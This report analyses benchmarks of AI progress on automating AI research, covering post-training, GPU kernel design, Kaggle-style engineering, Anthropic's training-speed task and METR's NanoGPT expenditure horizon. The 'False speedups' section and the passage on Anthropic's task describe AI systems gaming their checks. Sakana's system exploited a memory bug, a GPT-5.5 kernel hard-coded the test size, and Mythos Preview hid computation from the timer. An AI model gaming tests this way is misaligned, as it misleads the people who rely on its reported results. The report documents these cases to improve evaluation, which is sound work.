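Repeated runs of the same agent vary by a few points, but the rise is steep and covers several companies' models, so it is hard to attribute to chance. Scores rose 18.7 points in the seven months from September 2025 to April 2026. If they had kept rising at that rate, they would have reached about 47% by late November, 8 points above the best result here. That shortfall is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the comparison leaves out Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

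Scaffolds are a bigger problem for a trend line. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 31.7% in Claude Code and 39.0% in TrainExplorer, which first collects possible training methods from more than 300 papers and then changes one part of the process at a time. That 7-point gain is larger than the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 scored 19.0% in Codex and 26.9% in AutoTrainess, a scaffold that includes human advice on training. The 25–28% that Clark quotes is probably also partly due to changes in how the models were run. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 23.2% and 20.2% in the paper. PostTrainBench's changelog shows that the leaderboard then added a version of Opus 4.6 with a longer context window, and runs in which GPT-5.4 was told to continue whenever it stopped early.

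Developers can also train models for this task directly. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 281 practice tasks from published datasets and recorded stronger models working on them. They kept the good attempts, split them into 1,240 training examples and fine-tuned a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above the 27.8% GPT-5.5 scored in the same set-up. AI systems thus helped make another AI system better at training models. The result also means that a model can gain 17 points on the benchmark from a little targeted practice, with no sign that it has become as capable as GPT-5.5 in general.

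A forecaster also has to distinguish between the versions of the benchmark. OpenAI introduced PostTrainBench-Lite with GPT-5.6. Lite uses three base models, four targets and five hours, and its score is a share of the developers' gain, with each result limited to between 0 and 100%. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 53.0% on Lite and 27.8% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark score is 46% when converted to a share of the developers' gain, so most of the difference comes from the units.

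Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach around 30% relatively easily, by teaching a model to follow instructions and use the right format. They thought getting close to 50% would probably take reinforcement learning, learning from stronger models or new methods. The best agents are now in that harder range. TrainExplorer's average is 12 points below the developers', and competition mathematics and creative writing account for 60% of the gap. The agent scores 11.4% in mathematics, against the developers' 29.2%, and 34.7% in writing, against 70.2%. Agents have little left to gain on function calling, so a straight-line extrapolation of the average assumes that they will soon improve much faster on these two targets than they have so far.

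## Kernel design on KernelBench and its successors

Kernel design is the only skill in Clark's table without any scores. Testers have published many results on KernelBench, the best-known benchmark for it, since early 2025, but they used different chips and reference code and allowed from one to several hundred attempts per task. The results therefore don't form a consistent time series, and comparisons with expert-written kernels are better evidence of progress.

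### What a faster kernel saves

Chips can often calculate faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, so simple operations spend most of their time moving data. Suppose a model adds a constant to every number in a large array and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With one kernel per operation, the chip reads the array, adds the constant and writes the result to memory, then reads it back, applies ReLU and writes it again. A fused kernel does both steps while each number is on the chip, so it reads and writes the array only once. An Nvidia H100 moves about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so reading or writing a 3.35-gigabyte array takes about a millisecond. The separate kernels therefore need about four milliseconds, and the fused kernel needs about two.

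Expert kernels can save much more than this. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a kernel that computes attention, the operation that relates the words in a text to one another, without storing a very large intermediate table. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast with this kernel as with the widely used Hugging Face code.

The effect of a faster kernel on a whole model depends on how much of the model's running time the operation takes. If the operation takes a share *s* of the running time and the new kernel makes it *σ* times as fast, the model saves *s*(1 − 1/*σ*) of its running time. For example, doubling the speed of an operation that takes 10% of the running time saves 5% of the total.

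### How KernelBench scores a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) contains 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 whole networks. The model gets working PyTorch code and has to write a faster version with the same output. A program times both versions and checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance on five random inputs. PyTorch already uses expert-written kernels for common operations, so even a single matrix multiplication can be hard to speed up.

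The main measure, fast_p, is the share of all tasks for which the model's kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the reference. Suppose a model attempts five tasks. Four kernels are correct, with speedups of 3, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5, and the fifth runs ten times as fast but produces wrong outputs. Then fast_0, the share of correct kernels, is 80%. Two correct kernels are faster than the reference, so fast_1 is 40%. Only one is more than twice as fast, so fast_2 is 20%.

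Other testers report an average speedup, usually a geometric mean, which changes considerably depending on how they count failures. Averaging only the four correct kernels gives 1.16. Averaging all five attempts gives 1.35 if every failure or slowdown counts as 1, because a user would just keep the original code.

### Results on different terms

When KernelBench launched, DeepSeek R1 beat PyTorch on 12% of Level 1 tasks, 36% of Level 2 and 2% of Level 3 with one attempt per task, or about 20% of all tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues took the best of 100 samples instead of one, DeepSeek V3 rose from 4% to 37% on Level 2.

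METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) removed 45 KernelBench tasks with problems such as outputs that hardly depended on the input, and added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. METR's agent made up to 300 attempts per task, building on the faster ones. The average speedup from the best of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 was 1.81, compared with 1.05 for the original KernelBench results. Adding the newly released o3-mini raised it to 2.01. About four-fifths of the gain from 1.05 to 2.01 therefore came from better use of existing models.

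Two studies from 2026 tested newer general models, giving them few attempts. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used stricter tests and a faster PyTorch reference. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) tested 56 Level 1 tasks and compared each kernel with the fastest available PyTorch version, counting compiled versions, which fuse some operations automatically.

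| Test | Model | Chip | Attempts per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, February 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | L40S | 1 | faster than PyTorch on 20% of tasks |
| METR, February 2025 | best of four models | H100 | up to 300 per model | average speedup 2.01, counting failures as 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | H200 | 5 | faster on 53% of tasks; average speedup 0.88 for correct kernels |
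| Agarwal and colleagues, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 | A100 | 1 | faster on 39% of Level 1 tasks; median speedup 1.235 for these |

GPT-5.6 had one attempt instead of five and was measured against a stronger reference, so its lower score doesn't show that it is worse than GPT-5.5, which beat its reference on 52% of Level 1. For the same reasons, the drop in average speedup between 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that models got worse.

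The 20% at launch and the 53% for GPT-5.5 are probably the fairest figures to compare, since both tests used uncompiled PyTorch. GPT-5.5 had more attempts but also a faster reference and harder tests, and nobody has measured how far these differences cancel out. The improvement in correctness is clearer, since the reasoning models at launch failed on up to 55% of tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 98%.

The same kernels can score differently on different chips. DeepSeek R1's Level 2 kernels beat PyTorch on 36% of tasks on an L40S but 47% on an A10G. Scores also depend on the programming language. Agarwal and colleagues found that a small open model got none of the Level 1 tasks right in CUDA, Nvidia's own language, but 10.7% of them in Triton, a simpler language. The tolerance for numerical error has also varied. For ordinary 32-bit numbers, METR describes a tolerance of 0.01, Zhang and colleagues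 used 0.001, and the version of KernelBench that Agarwal and colleagues examined uses 0.0001.

Specially trained models and search systems need separate treatment, because their developers train for this one task or spend far more effort on each kernel. *AutoKernel* (2026) lists average speedups of 3.12x for CUDA-L1, a model fine-tuned to write kernels, and 2.3x for KernelFoundry, which evolves kernels over many generations.

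Meta's search system, KernelEvolve, generates hundreds of candidates and uses timings and error reports to decide which to develop further. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the system solved all 250 KernelBench tasks. Meta's blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) adds that every kernel was also faster than its PyTorch reference. That puts fast_1 at 100%, so KernelBench can no longer measure such systems' progress at that threshold. The significance of this result depends on the reference and the correctness check, both of which have produced false speedups.

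### False speedups

In February 2025, Sakana AI's *The AI CUDA Engineer* presented a search system for writing kernels and reported that it had sped up 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 and some operations running at least 50 times as fast. Outside testers could not reproduce the gains. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana had admitted by 24 February that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company then tightened its checks.

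*KernelBench v0.1*, a later update to the benchmark from its developers at the Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common trick that exploits reused memory. The grader runs the PyTorch version first, which leaves the right answer in the chip's memory. If the new kernel's output is assigned the same block of memory, a kernel that does nothing appears to return the right answer almost instantly. METR found such a result by hand and removed it.

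Other false speedups come from exploiting the test inputs. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the array was the size used in the test. The test inputs were never negative, so the output was always correct, and the kernel scored a 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues caught it by also running each kernel on negated, enlarged and shrunken inputs.

A kernel that computes almost nothing can pass a correctness check if the tolerance is loose. One task applies softmax, which turns a row of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Its rows have 393,216 entries, so a typical share is about 0.0000025. Agarwal and colleagues worked with 16-bit numbers, for which KernelBench tolerates errors of up to 0.01, so an array of zeros passes. One kernel for this task filled in only 0.3% of the output and scored a 283-fold speedup. Agarwal and colleagues found that zeros passed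 on four of the 60 tasks they examined, and they excluded those four from their results.

A correct kernel can also look much better than it is because the reference is slow. Recent Nvidia chips have special units for matrix multiplication, which PyTorch can use for 32-bit numbers with a small loss of precision. This takes one line of code to turn on, but the standard KernelBench reference leaves it off. A model can therefore score a large speedup by calling Nvidia's existing library with the setting on. When Zhang and colleagues turned it on for the reference too, GPT-5.5's average speedup on Level 2 fell from 1.67 to 0.88. The extra correctness tests then lowered it only to 0.85, so the slow reference had inflated this score far more than cheating had.

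Even with the correction, GPT-5.5 can speed up code. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch already uses the special units, it achieved an average speedup of 1.63 over uncompiled PyTorch on Level 2. However, a compiler could have made some of the same fusions automatically.

The Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends checking results against the chip's physical limits. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 can do at most 990 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers. The job therefore needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, and any shorter time means something is wrong. This check catches impossible results, but not modest speedups over a slow reference.

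### Where correctness and speed fail

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 176 tasks into 15 categories to identify the kinds of kernels that models get wrong. It compares five methods: Claude (version unspecified); AutoTriton, a model trained to write kernels; two agent systems based on DeepSeek-V3.2; and a fifth method that solved no tasks. GEAK, one of the agent systems, did best, getting 30.7% of tasks right, while Claude got 22.7% in one attempt. These scores are far below GPT-5.5's on KernelBench, but the tasks and models differ, and the pattern of failures is more informative than the overall scores.

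The four working methods produced correct kernels for an average of 40% of mathematical functions, 15% of matrix multiplications and 11% of fusion tasks. All 30 attempts at quantization tasks failed. These tasks use numbers stored in very few bits, and the kernels often compiled but gave inaccurate results.

One failed fusion task shows why combining steps is harder. The kernel had to raise *e* to the power of every number in an array and then average the results. GPU kernels process numbers in blocks of fixed size and fill empty places with zeros. Zeros don't change a sum, but GEAK's kernel applied the exponential after filling in the zeros, which turned each one into 1 because *e*⁰ is 1. With 1,000 numbers in a block of 1,024, the total would be 24 too high. Each step is standard code, and the mistake appears only when they are combined.

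Wang and colleagues found that 46.6% of correct kernels ran slower than PyTorch, and the median speedup was 1.0008, or practically no gain. The share of slower kernels ranged from 18% on an A100 to 76% on an L20, so the same methods could look successful or nearly useless depending on the chip alone.

Over several rounds of feedback, GEAK's share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while its average speedup fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. Part of this fall occurred because the average came to include newly corrected kernels, which were slower than those that had worked from the start. But Wang and colleagues also examined 352 edits and found that few were attempts to make a kernel faster. A slow time gives little indication of what to change, unlike an error message, which usually points to something specific to fix.

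*AscendGYM* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, measures how much agents can speed up working kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. Its 48 tasks come from real training and inference jobs, and the team has tested agents on the 17 easiest. Agents could try up to 80 versions per task, but about 70% of the combinations of model and scaffold achieved an average speedup below 1.2×. GPT-5.6 produced correct kernels for every task in both scaffolds, but its average speedup was 1.69× in Codex and 1.05× in Claude Code.

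*AscendGYM* also scores token use. Doubling a kernel's speed earns 100 points, minus up to 50 depending on how much of the token budget the agent had used when it found the improvement. An agent that doubles the speed halfway through its budget therefore earns 75 points.

Results on Ascend chips cannot simply be added to a series of Nvidia results. The kernel-writing system in AIKG's *KernelBench Level1 Kernel Generation Success Rate Report* solved 97 of the 100 Level 1 tasks on Nvidia hardware and 75 on Ascend. *CANN Bench*, a July 2026 paper from Huawei, argued that AI-written Ascend kernels still had no shared measurement scale of their own.

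### Competing with expert kernels

In early 2025, METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written kernel, to new constraints. METR warned that the agents' speedups over simple PyTorch code did not mean that agents could automate kernel engineering.

A year later, *AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 for seven days to speed up attention on Nvidia's B200 chip. The agent had the chip's documentation and the source code of FlashAttention-4, the latest attention kernel written by experts. It explored more than 500 ideas and produced a kernel up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's own library, cuDNN. These small gains are much more impressive than a 50-fold speedup over PyTorch, because experts had spent months on both FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN.

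That summer, kernels made by people with agents were still faster than those made by agents alone, according to *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), which compared kernels from a contest.

By October, agents needed less help. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code little more than an operation, access to a B200 GPU, and an instruction to beat the existing kernel by at least 20% without looking at it. The agent ran mainly on Claude Fable 5.1 and wrote its own tests. Its kernels were faster than the best open-source library on eight of ten operations, with average speedups from 1.14× to 2.34×. But on the forward pass of FlashAttention-4, they reached only 77% of the library's speed.

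The agent had an advantage in this comparison because each JustGoal kernel had to handle only one input size, while a library has to handle many. When the agent had to cover every size in an operation's definition, expert-designed tools and instructions still improved the results.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) addresses this weakness. Its agent, KernelSeek, wrote an attention kernel for Nvidia's Hopper chips that covers many input sizes and settings. The kernel was faster than cuDNN in 111 of the 145 test cases that both support. In less than two years, the best agents went from failing to adapt an expert attention kernel to beating current ones in many settings. This is stronger evidence of progress than any series of KernelBench scores, although it covers a small number of heavily studied operations.

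### AI-written kernels in production

In February 2025, Clark predicted in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that at least one AI-optimized CUDA kernel would be in wide use by the end of that year. KernelEvolve comes close to fulfilling this prediction. Meta says KernelEvolve's kernels help serve trillions of requests a day, but they run inside one company, and most are written in Triton rather than CUDA.

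Meta reports that KernelEvolve increased the inference throughput of one advertising model by more than 60% on Nvidia chips. The model already used compiled code and vendor libraries, so a slow reference is less likely to explain this speedup than those on KernelBench. On Meta's own MTIA chips, training throughput for another advertising model rose by more than 25%. Meta also says that work that took experts weeks now takes hours. These are all Meta's own figures, and they describe selected successes rather than the average result across its models.

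The largest speedup in the paper, 17-fold over PyTorch, was for an operation on MTIA. Public training data contains no code for these chips, so the system consults Meta's internal manuals while it works. Memorized solutions are therefore unlikely to explain its success there. Some of the benefit also comes from having a kernel at all, because without one Meta may have to run a data-preparation operation on separate servers, which adds 10–20 milliseconds of network delay.

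Gains this large may be harder to find in language models. Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of running time spent on operations that lack highly optimized kernels. For the language models they tested, the share was between 8.9% and 16.8%, and they estimated a realistic saving of 1–2.5%. For a recommendation model in use, the share was 58.2% and the estimated saving was 8.6%. Their estimates assume that kernels for matrix multiplication and attention can't be improved further, which the recent attention kernels show is too pessimistic. Even so, there is less to gain in a language model that already runs on expert kernels than in Meta's many custom operations.

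Small projects may also benefit from AI kernel design because it costs less. Human kernel engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel, which is worth paying only for code that will run for a very long time. METR calculated in 2025 that optimizing a program with o3-mini paid for itself after the program had run for an average of 27 hours on an H100.

### How much easy checking helps

The search results support Clark's caveat that easy verification makes kernel design unusually suited to AI. A program can compile and time a kernel quickly, so an agent can make hundreds of attempts and keep the best. METR's speedups were still rising after 200–300 attempts. Developers can also use the timings as a reward in training, and Meta says it trains smaller models this way on records of KernelEvolve's searches.

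A quick check can still be wrong, as Sakana found. Some requirements also take much longer to test. METR points out that a kernel used in training must keep training stable, which comparing outputs on five random inputs cannot establish. Quick feedback also did not help all agents equally. With up to 80 timed versions per task, GPT-5.6 in Claude Code gained only 5% on Ascend.

The caveat matters most when a forecaster treats kernel design as a sample of AI research. AVO tried 500 ideas in seven days, or about one every 20 minutes. If each idea took a two-week training run to test, trying 500 one after another would take 19 years.

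## Machine learning engineering and training speed

A faster kernel improves one operation. Other benchmarks test whether an agent can improve a whole machine learning program, by making its predictions more accurate or its training faster. Scores on two of these benchmarks rose steeply. But when METR gave agents a training program that people had already spent almost two years optimizing, the best agent made it about 1.5% faster.

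### Kaggle medals

On Kaggle, teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) turned 75 past contests into tasks, such as identifying dog breeds in photographs or predicting taxi fares. The agent trains a model and submits a file of predictions, normally within 24 hours on one mid-range GPU. Kaggle does not release the answers to its test sets, so OpenAI split each public training set into a new training set and a new test set. A program then calculates where the agent's score would have ranked on the contest's human leaderboard.

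The main measure is the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal. According to *When Agents Train Algorithms*, a medal requires finishing in the top 40% when fewer than 250 teams entered, in the top 100 for 250 to 999 teams, and in the top 10% for larger contests. A medal can therefore require beating anywhere from 60% to 90% of the field. The agents' medal rate is also not comparable with a person's, because Kaggle awards no medals in some of these contests, while OpenAI awards them in all. Some of the contests date from 2013, so agents can use methods that the original entrants did not know.

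Some tasks in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* are faulty. Its code repository lists four contests whose files leak the answers, which together account for 5.3 percentage points of the total score. In three more, the top score is hardly better than the median, so small differences decide the medals. OpenAI has postponed the repairs to a second version so that existing scores stay comparable.

### How much of the rise comes from search

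Clark's figures rise from 16.9% in October 2024, for o1-preview in the open-source scaffold AIDE, to 64.4% in February 2026, for Gemini 3 in a scaffold with search. Such scaffolds write many candidate solutions, score each on held-out training data, and spend the remaining time revising the most promising ones. This approach suits Kaggle problems because every attempt gets a numerical score.

OpenAI's leaderboard shows how much the scaffold matters when the model stays the same. All these runs took 24 hours.

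| Main model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.6% (MLAB) | 8.6% (AIDE) |
| o1-preview | 17.1% (AIDE) | 22.4% (R&D-Agent) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% (Famou-Agent) | 59.6% (Famou-Agent 2.0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.7% (Leeroo) | 61.3% (PiEvolve) |

Famou-Agent gained 16 points in 11 weeks without changing models. Its second version brought Gemini 2.5 Pro within two points of the best Gemini 3 Pro result on the leaderboard. Nobody has entered o1-preview in a scaffold from late 2025, so we can't divide the whole rise since 2024 between models and scaffolds, but a large part of it clearly came from better search.

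More time also helps. PiEvolve scored 52.0% with 12 hours and 61.3% with 24, although another scaffold, MLEvolve, reached 61.3% in 12 hours with the same main model. Repeated attempts also helped in 2024, when o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% for a single attempt to 34.1% for the best of eight. That comparison overstates the gain an agent could get on its own, because it uses the hidden test answers to pick the best attempt. A search scaffold has to choose using its own estimates, and the solution that looks best on the training data may not be best on the test.

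The highest score on the leaderboard, 77.8%, came from a system that combined four models, but it was flagged for using leaked test answers. The best unflagged score is 61.3%, slightly below Clark's figure. On the hardest group of contests, agents' scores rose from 11.7% in October 2024 to 42.2% in December 2025. MLEvolve scored the same on that group in February 2026, so its five-point overall lead came entirely from easier contests.

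Success on Kaggle has not carried over well to a more specialised field. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia et al. (2026) tested three of the MLE-Bench scaffolds, with GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models, on 20 medical imaging challenges. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile compared with human experts. Kenia et al. attribute this to gaps in both medical knowledge and engineering. The result doesn't undermine the MLE-Bench trend, but it is a reason not to treat a score on one set of public contests as a measure of machine learning engineering in general.

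### People and agents on the same clock

MLE-Bench compares the results of an agent's one-day run with those of people who often worked for weeks. RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, gives agents and people the same amount of time. Its seven tasks are to write a fast kernel, speed up a fine-tuning script, repair a model with scrambled embeddings, use small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one, build a language model without certain basic operations, fine-tune GPT-2 as a chatbot, and write a scaffold for programming problems. The starting code scores 0 and a strong expert solution scores 1. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts.

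With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours divided among several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents' lead at two hours was so large partly because the experts were still learning the code and had made little progress. Agents wrote and tested solutions much faster but gained less from extra time.

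The models in that comparison are long out of date, and agents' lead may well last beyond two hours now. But in July 2026, METR still described agents as better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. A forecaster who tracks scores at one fixed budget will miss this, because an agent can score much higher at two hours than its predecessors and still stop improving with more time long before a person would.

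### Anthropic's training-speed task

Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors (CPUs), without a GPU, and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. The score is the old running time divided by the new one, averaged over many attempts. Clark cites four results:

| Model | Speedup | Speedup gained per month since the previous row | Running time left |
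|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2.9× | – | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16.5× | 2.3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 30× | 4.5 | 3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 52× | 11 | 2% |

Progress accelerates sharply on an ordinary chart of the speedup but plateaus on a chart of the running time, because the first model removed 66% of the running time and the last two together removed only another 4%.

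On a logarithmic chart, progress slows slightly. The doubling time is the number of months divided by the number of doublings, log₂(new speedup / old speedup). From May to November that is 6 / log₂(16.5/2.9) = 6/2.51, or 2.4 months. From November to April it is 5 / log₂(52/16.5) = 5/1.66, or 3.0 months. Rounding the dates exaggerates this slowdown. Opus 4.5 came out in late November and Mythos Preview in early April, so the second period was closer to four and a half months, which gives a doubling time of 2.7 months.

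All three charts are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A team with a fixed number of computers cares about the speedup itself, because a 52-fold speedup lets it run 52 times as many experiments. Someone waiting for a single run that used to take 100 minutes gains little if it takes two minutes instead of three. The logarithmic scale is the most natural for extrapolation because the speedups from separate optimizations multiply. For example, two changes that each halve the running time make the program four times as fast. However, the next doubling may be harder to find, and the hardware limits how fast the program can run.

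### A bug in the series

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a bug had affected every earlier run. The virtual machines used several types of CPU, and the measured speedup depended on which type a run happened to get. Anthropic fixed the hardware and retested ten models, with about 30 attempts each. It added Claude Opus 5 in July.

| Model | Clark's figure | On fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.9× | 3.95× |
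| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30× | 30.75× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 52× | 60.81× |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | – | 69.61× |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | – | 68.54× |

With the corrected values, the doubling time falls from 2.9 months before November to 2.7 months between November and April, so the slowdown becomes a slight acceleration. If the second period runs to June instead, its doubling time is 3.4 months, which is again a slowdown. The original Mythos Preview result is also uncertain, because Anthropic's April system card gives 51.91× while the June one lists the published value as 42.42×. The doubling time from November to April ranges from 2.7 to 3.7 months, depending on whether one uses the corrected value or one of these two. The data show a roughly 15-fold rise in 11 months, but they are not good enough to tell whether the rate changed during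 that time.

After April, the best score rose by less than 15%. That looks like a plateau on any scale, though it covers only three months.

The average also depends on how long a model keeps optimizing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.64×, well below the 50.67× of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further optimization and judged the result good enough, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. A model can also raise its score without making training faster. Mythos Preview identified a function that the timer did not cover and moved all the relevant computation there, leaving only a lookup to be timed. Anthropic excluded the attempts in which its checks found a problem.

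In July, Anthropic added a harder version of the task that starts from code an expert has already optimized. Opus 5 made this code 14.19 times as fast and Mythos 5 made it 8.36 times as fast, although the two had almost the same result on the original task. If the starting code is the expert solution that runs four times as fast as the original program, Opus 5 finished at about 57 times the original speed, less than the 68.54 times it reached from the unoptimized program. The harder version also uses a more neutral prompt, which may have led the models to try less hard.

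The series ends there. Anthropic skipped these tasks for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September because recent models had passed the highest human thresholds on many of them (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

### What the human reference calibrates

Anthropic's human baseline for this task is a fourfold speedup in four to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 3.34× on the corrected hardware and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.55×, so Anthropic's models passed what an expert can do in roughly a day between August and September 2025.

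A person takes four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup, but the time needed for a 52-fold speedup depends on how much harder further gains become. A fourfold speedup is two doublings, so each doubling takes two to four hours on average. If every later doubling took the same time, reaching 52× would take 11 to 23 hours. If the hours rose in proportion to the speedup, it would take 52 to 104. If people ran out of ideas at 20×, they would never reach 52×.

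Anthropic's kernel task suggests how unevenly speedup can rise with human time. Anthropic equates a 4× speedup with one hour of human work, 200× with eight hours and 300× with 40 hours. The speedup therefore doubles more than five times between one and eight hours, but grows by only about half a doubling over the next 32 hours. The training-speed task has a single human reference point, which is not enough to show where its curve bends. METR (2026) notes that many tasks with continuous scores likewise compare agents with a single level of human effort, and gives the Opus 5 system card as an example.

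The reference also applies only to this program, which is small and has plenty of inefficiency to remove. Anthropic reported a speedup of almost 70× for Mythos 5, but judged in the same document that AI was still well short of doubling the overall pace of the company's AI progress.

### The expenditure horizon

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares agents with human performance across a range of budgets instead of with a single human threshold. Let *A*(*x*) be the improvement an agent makes with a budget of *x* dollars, and *H*(*x*) the improvement people make with the same budget. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which *A*(*x*) = *H*(*x*). The agent is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it.

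METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) had argued in April that such contests are especially useful when the task resembles real AI research and has a history of progress by many people, because that history gives a rough idea of what each gain required.

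To estimate the human cost, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records. The six records took about 140 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1% speedup. A language model estimated the effort behind the other contributions from their code, and METR raised those estimates by 58% because the model's estimates for the six known records were too low. Both methods suggest roughly 16 hours per 1% speedup. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

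The true time per record could easily be higher. METR left out background thinking and discussion, which one contributor put at around 500 hours over 18 records, or 28 hours per record. Including it would roughly double the time for a typical record.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for model fees and the chips for their experiments. They started from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from keeping the fastest of many noisy timings and disappeared when METR timed their programs again, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300, with a final speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300, with about 1.5%.

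These horizons depend heavily on the human estimate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The dollar values change by a factor of 120 for Opus 4.8, and the order of the two models reverses in the top row, even though the agents' speedups are the same throughout. An agent that has stopped improving can still have a long horizon if human work is expensive, because people then need a large budget to match it. The speedup at a fixed budget would be a steadier measure of a trend over time, and the horizon could help interpret it.

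A company also may not get the same gain from running an agent a second time, even if the agent has a long horizon. METR compares agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. The first picker gathers those apples cheaply, but a second picker of the same height finds few left.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and judged that those worth merging accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He called GPT-5.5's faster data loader the "coolest one", but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs". Some changes were brittle tricks, such as stopping training at the first check that reached the target accuracy.

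### Why the starting point matters

Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's program about 33 times as fast and the NanoGPT program 1.5% faster. The tasks use different hardware and rules, but the main reason for the gap is probably how much people had already optimized each program. Human progress on NanoGPT also slowed as the program improved. A 1% speedup cost about $200 of labour before record 19, mostly spent adapting known techniques, and about $2,500 afterwards.

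Starting agents from an early record can also test their memory of later ones. When METR first ran agents from record 12, set in November 2024, their output showed knowledge of later records. Opus 4.7's output included a plan to apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had introduced two records later. No model showed any knowledge of the records after 78, but agents that start from record 78 begin with code that already includes some AI-written optimizations. Each optimization leaves less for the next agent to find, so horizons measured from the newest record could shrink even while agents improve.

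The optimized start is more relevant for forecasting AI research, because frontier companies have already made the easy improvements to their training code. METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on NanoGPT. Their gains were worth one or two typical human contributions, compared with total human labour worth about $250,000. The runs did not measure how much faster people would be with an agent's help. METR's harness was inefficient, with experiments making up 70–90% of most runs' costs. However, METR doubts that a cheaper harness would have raised the final speedups much.

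The measure works only while agents' returns diminish faster than people's. If that stopped being true across all of frontier AI development, the curves would no longer cross, and METR says this would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

By September, METR had tested Mythos 5.1 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the contest, and Anthropic had published METR's findings. The model did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, and METR considered the result consistent with an above-trend increase in some abilities relevant to AI research. METR gave no speedup or horizon, so the result can't extend the July series. METR also thought Anthropic might plausibly have optimized the models' training for similar tasks, in which case part of the improvement would be specific to speedruns.

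## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

NanoGPT results are reported in dollars, MLE-Bench scores in medals, and Anthropic's training-speed scores in multiples of the original speed. Clark looks at such measures side by side, so two readers who accept every score can still see different trends. Combining the scores statistically replaces part of the readers' judgement with a formula. Other people can then rerun it without certain benchmarks, or check an old forecast against later scores. The formula also needs assumptions, which matter most for judging whether progress has sped up.

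### Ability, difficulty and slope

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Its method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions.

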